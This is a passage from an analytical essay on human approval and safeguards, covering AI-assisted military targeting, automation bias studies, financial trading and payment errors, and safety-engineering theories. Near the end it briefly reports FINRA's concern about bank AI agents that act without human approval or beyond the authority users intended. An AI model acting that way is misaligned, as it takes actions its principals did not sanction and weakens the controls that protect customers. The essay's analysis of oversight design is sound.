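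### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

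The public information may matter most, because it gives reviewers a source that does not share the database's errors. But Maven can't correct the official database, so unless people do, anyone who looks up the same entry through another system will see the same error.

How much the new flags help depends on which explanation of Minab is correct. If reviewers had no sign that the entry was old, a flag would have alerted them, but if commanders passed over earlier warnings, they might pass over a new flag too. Software that withheld the target until a named person had resolved the discrepancy would be more effective. Central Command could test either arrangement by placing known schools and clinics on exercise target lists under military labels and counting how many reach final approval.

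Brian Hudson proposes a different safeguard in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026): a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that gravely harms civilians. This would not have saved the children in Minab, but it could have stopped commanders from using the same database in the same way in the following weeks. The drawback is that a pause could also have given Iran time to recover.

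### Approval in seconds

Reviewers can also approve a target quickly because they have agreed to check very little. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding about 90 per cent of the identifications correct. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

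That check could detect an error only when the system had marked a woman. A civilian man who shared a militant's name would pass, and the officer would have missed close to 100 per cent of such errors, however alert he was. Giving him ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would have helped only if he had used the extra time to examine other evidence.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule would not by itself refute the officers, because they were describing daily practice, which can drift from the rules. Records of how long each review took, what material the analyst opened and how often analysts refused approval would be much better evidence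 for either side.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. Intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

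Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. He calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, but also notes that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The incident fits the definition of automation bias only if the analyst trusted a wrong answer despite other evidence, and the analyst may have had no other evidence to weigh.

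How officials found the mistake matters even more to anyone designing a chain. If a second analyst found it by routinely comparing the report with its sources, the chain worked, though later than it should have. If somebody just happened to know what the ship was carrying, the chain failed and officials caught the error by luck, much as a test engineer exposed the Mars lander's fault by pressing a button too early. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor officers have always briefed colleagues without explaining where their information came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source. Requiring every claim in a report to link to the original evidence would address that problem, however officials caught this error.

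### Who follows the machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of reliance experimentally in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser appeared to be.

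People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. People's responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer rely on it too much. The pattern does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, and those who know more about AI differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. In the later experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which is some reason to expect trained officers to do better.

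### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Horowitz led the Pentagon office responsible for revising Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can readily understand. People who authorise or use these weapons must follow the law of war.

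The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include human-supervised defences that protect bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot in its automatic mode fits that description.

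A strike like the one on Minab could meet all of these requirements. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, and a Tomahawk flies to a target that a person has selected. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, but the directive sets no limit on how old the intelligence behind that decision may be. Like the promises about nuclear launch, the directive does more to ensure that a human decides than to ensure that the human has sound information.

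### Speed and checking

Delay can also kill people. A missile launcher may fire within minutes of coming into view, and a Patriot crew under heavy attack cannot study every track. Cooper has said that AI tools help commanders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and Klare reports that officials credit Maven's speed with stopping Iran from rebuilding what American forces had destroyed. Before Maven, commanders had to consult eight or nine separate systems, which could also cause errors.

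The argument for using AI to check targets is stronger still, because people made the original mistake in Minab. Albergotti points out that software can take in far more information than human analysts, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings of a target by 97 per cent. At that rate one person could complete about 33 assessments in the time that one used to take, more than making up for the cut in Central Command's team from ten people to one. But The Intercept gives no figure for accuracy, and a person working at that rate would have much less time to notice an error in each assessment.

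Critics answer that militaries tend to use the time they save to strike more targets. If AI halved the share of wrong targets but tripled the number of strikes, wrong strikes would rise by half. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warns that approval could become a formality, and witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also worries about over-reliance on AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which makes people responsible whatever software they use.

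There is little evidence on whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures measure image recognition, and the software has changed since. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examines Maven's early use in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian deaths rose, but this does not show that Maven was the cause, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. The military's claim of greater precision still needs evidence.

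The military would have to count its mistakes to provide better evidence. In May, Cooper said that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after 13,629 munitions had been used, and that his command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Without a reliable count, Central Command can't tell how many wrong targets its reviewers approved or whether the changes to Maven have reduced that number.

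Commanders can approve some targets faster than others. They have little time to find a second source on a launcher that is about to fire, but plenty for a building that has stood for years. A rule could therefore remove any fixed site from the target list unless somebody has recently checked it against evidence from outside the target database. Commanders would then have to delay the order to strike 1,000 targets in a day until the checks were done, or strike fewer targets.

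## Human approval in payments and trading

A bank is more likely to recover money it sent by mistake than a commander is to recall a missile. Courts and regulators publish detailed accounts of mistakes in payments and trading, which describe people approving transactions that nobody intended and automatic limits stopping part of what people had approved.

### Three approvals of the same mistake

Citibank was the agent for the lenders on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant that it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders interest of about $7.8 million, a figure reported by Lake (2025) in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal, three years before it was due. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In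 Re* (2022), an opinion in the lawsuit that followed, gives this sequence:

1. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a newer Revlon loan, and were owed interest to date. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay every lender interest to date, and sent Citibank the money for it.
2. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. The employee then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.
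3. Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user suppressed this. Citibank's manual told users to enter the wash account in three fields, named "front", "fund" and "principal".
4. The first employee, called the maker, filled in only "principal".
5. The second, called the checker, reviewed the entry and believed that the principal would stay in the bank. He emailed the third, the approver, with a note that the principal was set to go to the wash account.
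6. The approver believed the same thing and let the transaction go ahead. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day.

Citibank called this its "six-eye" procedure. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three misunderstood the software in the same way, so their checks were not independent despite the differences in employer, location and rank. Multiplying their miss rates would leave out this common-cause failure.

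Citibank was about to pay out more than 100 times what Revlon had sent it, and someone who knew nothing about Flexcube might have done better by comparing the two amounts.

### 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order program accepted the size of a sale either in dollars or in units of a share index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, the trader typed 58 million in the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the program created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

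The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Next, a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the "soft" warnings with one click, and chose to override them. One warning was meant to catch baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing price it showed only that the program could not find the total. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

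| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loaded it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained available to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

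The trader's two clicks did not stop any of the sale. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but the most effective protection was the trading algorithm's division of each order into small pieces to sell over the whole day, a feature meant for another purpose. As a result, the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion after 14 minutes, or 0.3 per cent of the basket, though this was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and the broker lost $48 million.

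The people monitoring the trading did not catch the error either. The desk that normally watched these trades had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order because of staff leave. The second desk did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

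The trader found the error by looking at a different system, which measured the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made a much larger error in April 2024, though no money left the bank. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report based partly on an internal account, describes what happened. Four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil had become stuck after a sanctions check. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not. A second person checked the transaction and also missed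 the error, and the bank posted the transaction the next morning.

A third employee, who was not approving the entry, caught the error 90 minutes later after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Like the trader in London, this employee saw the error's effect on other figures rather than rereading the entry.

Citigroup told Lake that nobody could have executed a payment of this size and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This assurance is more convincing for an $81 trillion error than for an $81 million one, which may look like an ordinary payment at a large bank. Citigroup recorded 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to The Irish Times. These figures count only wrong payments that the bank recovered.

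### Knight Capital and the missing second review

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a technician who installed new trading software on seven servers and missed the eighth.

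The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. When orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, it bought and sold without stopping. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, which left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

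The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and that nobody did so. It concluded that a simple double check could have prevented the accident. This check would have differed from the review in the Revlon case because a second technician could have looked directly at all eight servers and established whether their code matched. A program could have made the same comparison.

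Knight's staff had other chances to find the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position growing on their risk monitor, which did not display the relevant limits and could not stop orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

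When Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's safeguards in 2011, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the program that sent orders to the market malfunctioned.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion, NBC5 reported. Regulators investigated the fund manager Waddell & Reed's sale of 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their findings.

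The fund manager's program began selling at 2.32 pm. It kept its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. High-frequency traders also passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the program sold faster when there were too few real buyers. If this trading doubled the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's sales would have risen from 900 a minute to 1,800.

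The chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission told Congress that there was no suggestion the large seller had done anything wrong. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared records from the day of the crash with those from the previous three days in *The Flash Crash*, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Ordinary, permitted behaviour by several parties therefore produced the crash, much as in Perrow's normal accidents, although his theory starts from small failures.

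One possible exception is the trader Navinder Sarao. In 2015 American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders and then cancelling them to move the price. He allegedly made $850,000 that day (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). A millisecond-by-millisecond study of the trading, co-written by a former SEC commissioner, found it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016). Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which establishes that he broke a rule but not that the crash would have been avoided if he had followed it.

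### Sorting the causes

Three of these accidents did begin with an ordinary individual error: a number in the wrong field, zeros left in place, or a missed server. The four classes still help explain why the next steps did not catch the error.

| Step that failed | Class | What would change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Revlon: three approvals | Rules followed | Proof that one of the three knew the manual's instruction about the fields (broken rule), or that the team usually ignored it (drift) |
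| London: the price feed | Component failure | None likely |
| London: overriding the warnings | Rules followed | A written duty to read them, which traders kept (broken rule) or usually ignored (drift) |
| $81 trillion: the second check | Rules followed or broken rule | Instructions showing whether the checker had to compare the entry with the original payment |
| Knight: no second review | Rules followed | A written procedure that applied to this software |
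| Flash Crash: the large sale and the trading around it | Rules followed | Proof that the crash would not have happened without spoofing |

The staff in these cases followed the rules, but their employers did not. The SEC found that Knight had violated a rule on market access, and the FCA found that Citigroup's broker lacked adequate controls. The FCA fined the broker £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). These regulators placed most of the responsibility on the firms, which had designed the work and could change it to prevent another accident.

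### Hard limits

A hard limit is a threshold that software enforces and the person placing the order can't override. According to the FCA, a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole London trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank didn't extend it to London until 11 days after the accident.

The right limit is hard to set. London already had a hard limit on each order within a basket, but it was set at $2 billion, so most of the orders went through. The new basket limit is $4 billion, 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could still get through. A much lower limit would block legitimate trades, and somebody would have to grant exceptions. If there were many, that person could end up approving them as routinely as the trader dismissed the warnings.

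The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. The market access rule requires controls that stop orders once a firm's total exposure passes a set amount. American brokers have had to comply with the rule since 2011, and Knight violated it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

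### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause interrupted programs that were reacting to one another, though it was too short for people to meet and make a decision.

Citigroup's trading system had its own circuit breaker, which suspended orders for a share once its price moved by 15 per cent. The threshold had been 5 per cent until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the accident in 2022. The 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

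Staff had a sensible reason for raising the breaker's threshold, since a breaker that trips on ordinary price swings stops customers from trading on the days when many most want to. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins, which can push prices down faster. A firm that temporarily loosens a breaker should set a date when the old threshold returns unless someone renews the change.

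### Delayed settlement

Settlement is when money or shares change hands. American share trades normally settle one business day after the parties agree to them, which leaves some time to find a mistake. The Revlon wires had no such delay. Citibank discovered the error the next day, so an overnight hold might have been enough to stop the payments, but only if staff would still have noticed the error had the money not left.

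The trial judge in the Revlon case suggested that banks always send a standard notice a fixed time before each payment, according to Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021). A payment that arrived without one would then look like a mistake to the recipient.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a one-day hold on the $7.8 million that Citibank meant to send would have cost about $1,070, far less than the $894 million it paid by mistake. Holding every payment would be much more expensive, because some customers need their money the same day and a longer wait gives either side more time to go bankrupt before paying. A bank could reserve the hold for unusual cases, such as a payment larger than the funds the bank has received to make it.

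### Reversal

Some lenders returned about $385 million to Citibank, but others refused to give back more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They had a strong reason to keep the money because Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent and other investors would have paid only 20 to 30 per cent of face value for its debt. The trial court ruled in their favour in February 2021. In September 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set that judgment aside, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. By then Citibank had spent more than two years trying to recover the money.

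The law firm Vinson & Elkins reports that after the first ruling, banks began adding "erroneous payment" clauses to loan agreements to avoid the same result. These clauses make recovery more predictable, but the recipient must still have the money and be within a court's jurisdiction. A criminal who has tricked a bank into paying will usually have transferred the money elsewhere.

Exchanges can also reverse trades. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades in 286 securities made between 2.40 and 3.00 pm at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last earlier price, according to the SEC. If a share had previously traded at $40, a sale at $16 was cancelled but one at $17 stood, even though the same disorder had hurt both sellers. Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, because someone who bought at $16 and quickly resold the shares at $35 would lose the purchase but still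 have to deliver on the sale. If buyers fear this, fewer of them will buy during the next crash.

### Why these safeguards suit finance

Mistakes in payments and trading are often easier to catch and correct than military ones. Software can flag an absurd sum without knowing what the trader intended, but it can't flag the coordinates of a school that a database lists as part of a military base, because the numbers look normal. Holding a payment overnight costs some interest, while a missile would land long before an overnight hold on its warning ended. A bank can also recover most of what it lost if the money is returned with interest.

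The advantage has limits even in finance. Knight's loss left it short of capital, and within a year it merged with another company. Its unwanted trades also moved the prices of dozens of shares, so some investors got worse prices. Reversal works best for a payment between two known parties who can both survive the wait. Where harm is permanent, hard limits and delays can still help if they take effect before the action, but if a limit is set too high, the resulting harm can't be undone.

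### AI agents in banks

Banks are adopting AI agents for tasks such as preparing loan documents. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes two problems with having people review this work: a proper check can take too long, and reviewers who find the task dull may not really check the work.

Patrick Hall, of George Washington University's business school, gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He warns that banks may advertise the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. Such a long check can still be worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer costs $80 an hour, or $880 in total, and catches 80 per cent of errors. If one set of documents in 100 contains an error, the check pays for itself when the average error costs more than $110,000. If only one set in 10,000 contains an error, the average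 error must cost more than $11 million.

Hall also expects reviewers to get bored when they check every day and find nothing wrong. An innovation officer at a Connecticut bank told American Banker that the output had become so good that "it feels like the AI understands things better than we do", and that he could see verification being neglected. The publisher Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework:

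| Factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | 34% |
| Misaligned incentives | 27% |
| Skills gap | 21% |
| Shadow AI (tools that staff use without approval) | 17% |

The survey measures bankers' worries, not how often reviewers miss errors. The first two answers may describe the same problem, since an employee whose pay depends on speed has a reason to accept the machine's output.

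The consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in the AI's output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. But anonymous results remove the individual feedback that discouraged shirking in the experiments on shared monitoring. A bank could tell each reviewer their own result privately and give the team only the average. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing this with their accuracy, rotating reviews among teams, and bringing in outside experts. Those experts would need to see the borrower's original records as well as the agent's summary.

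Regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists among the risks agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. It sets no detailed requirements on these points and doesn't specify how well the human has to check.

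Older rules are stricter in some respects. The market access rule covers the orders a broker sends to an exchange, so a broker cannot avoid it by having an AI agent generate them. The rule requires automatic limits, a review of the controls at least once a year, and a certificate signed by the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate five months before the accident, after eight senior employees had given similar assurances. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. A bank that gives an agent access to payments can get more protection from a cap on the agent's total daily payments, enforced by software the agent can't change, than from another signed certificate.

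## Choosing between more safeguards, a simpler system and none

If an organisation tests its approval chain and finds that too much harm gets through, it can add safeguards, redesign the work so that less can go wrong, or stop doing it. Researchers disagree about which to choose. Charles Perrow would abandon the most dangerous systems and make others simpler and looser. High-reliability researchers would copy the organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents. Nancy Leveson and other systems engineers would design the hazards out.

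### Perrow's case for giving some technologies up

Perrow distrusts added safeguards because each one is another part that can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest of the system. Dulac and colleagues, who disagree with him about much else, repeat his example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

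He does not want to abandon every system that is prone to normal accidents. His recommendations depend on how catastrophic an accident could be and how much it would cost to do without the technology. *Book Review* describes how he sorted technologies on this basis in 1984:

| Recommendation | When it applies | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Great potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
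| Restrict | Somewhat less risk, or more expensive alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

Chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, yet Perrow would keep them because they would be so hard to replace. His measure of catastrophic potential also includes accidents that start with a single broken part, so his case against nuclear power depends only partly on his theory of normal accidents. It also depends on his estimate of how hard nuclear power would be to replace. A government that believes its nuclear weapons prevent wars would disagree with him that it could easily do without them.

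Perrow also considers redesign, but expects it to be expensive. *Accidents, Normal* reports that Canada's reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The American design came from the nuclear navy, and power companies scaled it up to save money. Perrow doubts that owners will pay for safety when other people bear much of the loss. One large reinsurance company, he writes, made so much money by moving premiums between currencies that it cut its property inspectors and insured riskier buildings. Its trading gains more than covered the extra claims, while the public faced more fires and explosions.

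### What high-reliability organisations do

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is a study of aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. In the abstract of a later reprint, Rochlin and colleagues accepted that Perrow's idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in both experience and theory, but they wanted to explain the exceptions.

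They give much of the credit to the way authority shifts among the crew. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. In a crisis, the people who know most about the problem make the decision, whatever their rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until they solve it or someone better able to solve it takes over. Crew members also check one another's work. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them.

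Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later described five habits of such organisations: treating small errors as signs of larger trouble, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to the work as it happens, preparing to recover from surprises, and deferring to expertise.

In the Revlon case, deference to expertise would have meant asking someone who understood the loan software, whatever their rank, instead of a senior manager who did not.

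Other organisations can easily go wrong when they copy the sailor's power to abort a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that a sailor can abort a landing but can't order one. After an aborted landing, the aircraft flies away into a nearly empty sky. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and there have been such near misses. An organisation should therefore let many people stop an action only if stopping leaves everyone safe.

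An organisation that lets many people halt a job must also be able to tolerate false alarms. If 20 people can each halt a job, and each independently does so needlessly 1 per cent of the time, they will halt about 18 per cent of sound jobs (1 − 0.99²⁰). On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, a needlessly halted landing means the pilot flies another circuit, but in a hospital a needless halt could delay urgent treatment.

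People who have the authority to object do not always use it. In 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their captain, although their job descriptions required them to. The newsletter concludes that the submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours.

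### Leveson's objection to both schools

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it consistently produces its chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. A reactor of the Chernobyl design is also reliable in this sense, with a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

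The distinction between reliability and safety also applies to people. An operator who follows a wrong procedure is reliable but unsafe, as at Three Mile Island, while one who prevents an accident by breaking procedure is unreliable but safe. High-reliability researchers admire the second operator, but Leveson's group warns that operators who ignored procedures have also caused many losses. Usually people can tell only afterwards whether the operator should have followed the procedure. Letting the person on the spot decide therefore helps only if that person knows enough about the rest of the system.

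Leveson's group also thinks the two schools pay too much attention to backups, which Perrow considers dangerous and high-reliability researchers consider valuable. Backups protect loosely coupled systems against random failures, but they do not correct a faulty design. The group prefers to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, making plugs that fit only the right socket, or installing a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door. Where that isn't possible, designers can limit the damage, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink.

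These measures have equivalents in an approval chain. If Citibank's software had offered a simple way to pay Revlon's interest alone, nobody would have had to stop the principal from being paid out too. The "erroneous payment" clauses that banks later adopted serve the same purpose as lifeboats.

Designers cannot remove every hazard. They have to recognise a hazard before they can design it out, although measures like lifeboats can protect people from hazards nobody foresaw. Some hazards cannot be removed without defeating the system's purpose, as with a missile. Dulac and colleagues accept that most safety decisions involve trade-offs, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much risk is acceptable.

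However, safety may add less time and expense than managers expect. Leveson's group modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because it created more rework. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the model's assumptions and don't describe what happened at NASA.

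### Whether complexity is a choice

Perrow and Leveson agree more than their criticisms suggest on the value of simpler, looser systems. Perrow writes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser. A jet engine is simpler in this sense than a piston engine, and separate routes made air traffic control less tightly coupled. Leveson's group also uses air traffic control as an example. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between sectors, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

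Air traffic control is therefore weak evidence that good organisation can make a tightly coupled system safe. The dispute over aircraft carriers is less clear. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that flight operations are so complex that nobody can know the content and sequence of every task. Leveson's group answers by quoting Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who say that people in high-reliability organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing".

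Both descriptions can be true, because a carrier may have more tasks than anyone can remember without those tasks affecting one another in unforeseen ways. The researchers also made their observations in peacetime, when crews can postpone flights. Dulac and colleagues suspect that carriers are less safe in combat, but found no statistics to compare. One of their two examples, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier.

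The disagreement matters most for nuclear power. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, so Perrow thinks there is a limit to how much designers can improve reactors. Leveson's group distinguishes the physical process from the machine that people build around it, and attributes the uniformity of American reactors to politics. No design can eliminate the heat, but some give operators more time to deal with it. If the Canadian reactors are as forgiving as Perrow reports, they support Leveson's view that designers have a choice, though their lower efficiency supports Perrow's doubt that owners will choose such designs.

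The same distinction applies to nuclear warning: a government can't slow down an incoming missile, but it can choose not to launch on warning.

A system with fewer parts is not always simpler to control. Ontario's government closed its water-testing laboratory, and private companies took over the work. Nobody required them to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials lost information they needed. Contaminated water later made 2,400 people ill in the town of Walkerton, and seven died. Before removing a step from an approval chain, the designer should check who relies on the information from that step.

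### Whether organisations learn from near misses

Admirers of high-reliability organisations say they learn from near misses, simulations and stories about what could go wrong, because they can't wait for catastrophes to teach them. Sagan found much less learning in the American nuclear forces. According to Perrow's summary, units protected their own interests, often failed to learn from accidents, and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse.

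The chemical industry provides evidence for both views. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a company plant in West Virginia had a similar but much smaller accident. Government inspectors had declared that plant very safe shortly before. They returned after the accident, called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal if conditions such as the wind and the number of people nearby had been the same.

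Perrow takes this as evidence that catastrophes need an unlucky combination of conditions. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse came to a more favourable view of regulators in *Averting Catastrophe*. They studied cases including toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and DNA research to find out why risky civilian technologies had produced close calls in the United States but no catastrophes. According to The Scientist, they had assumed that the government had regulated these technologies badly, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

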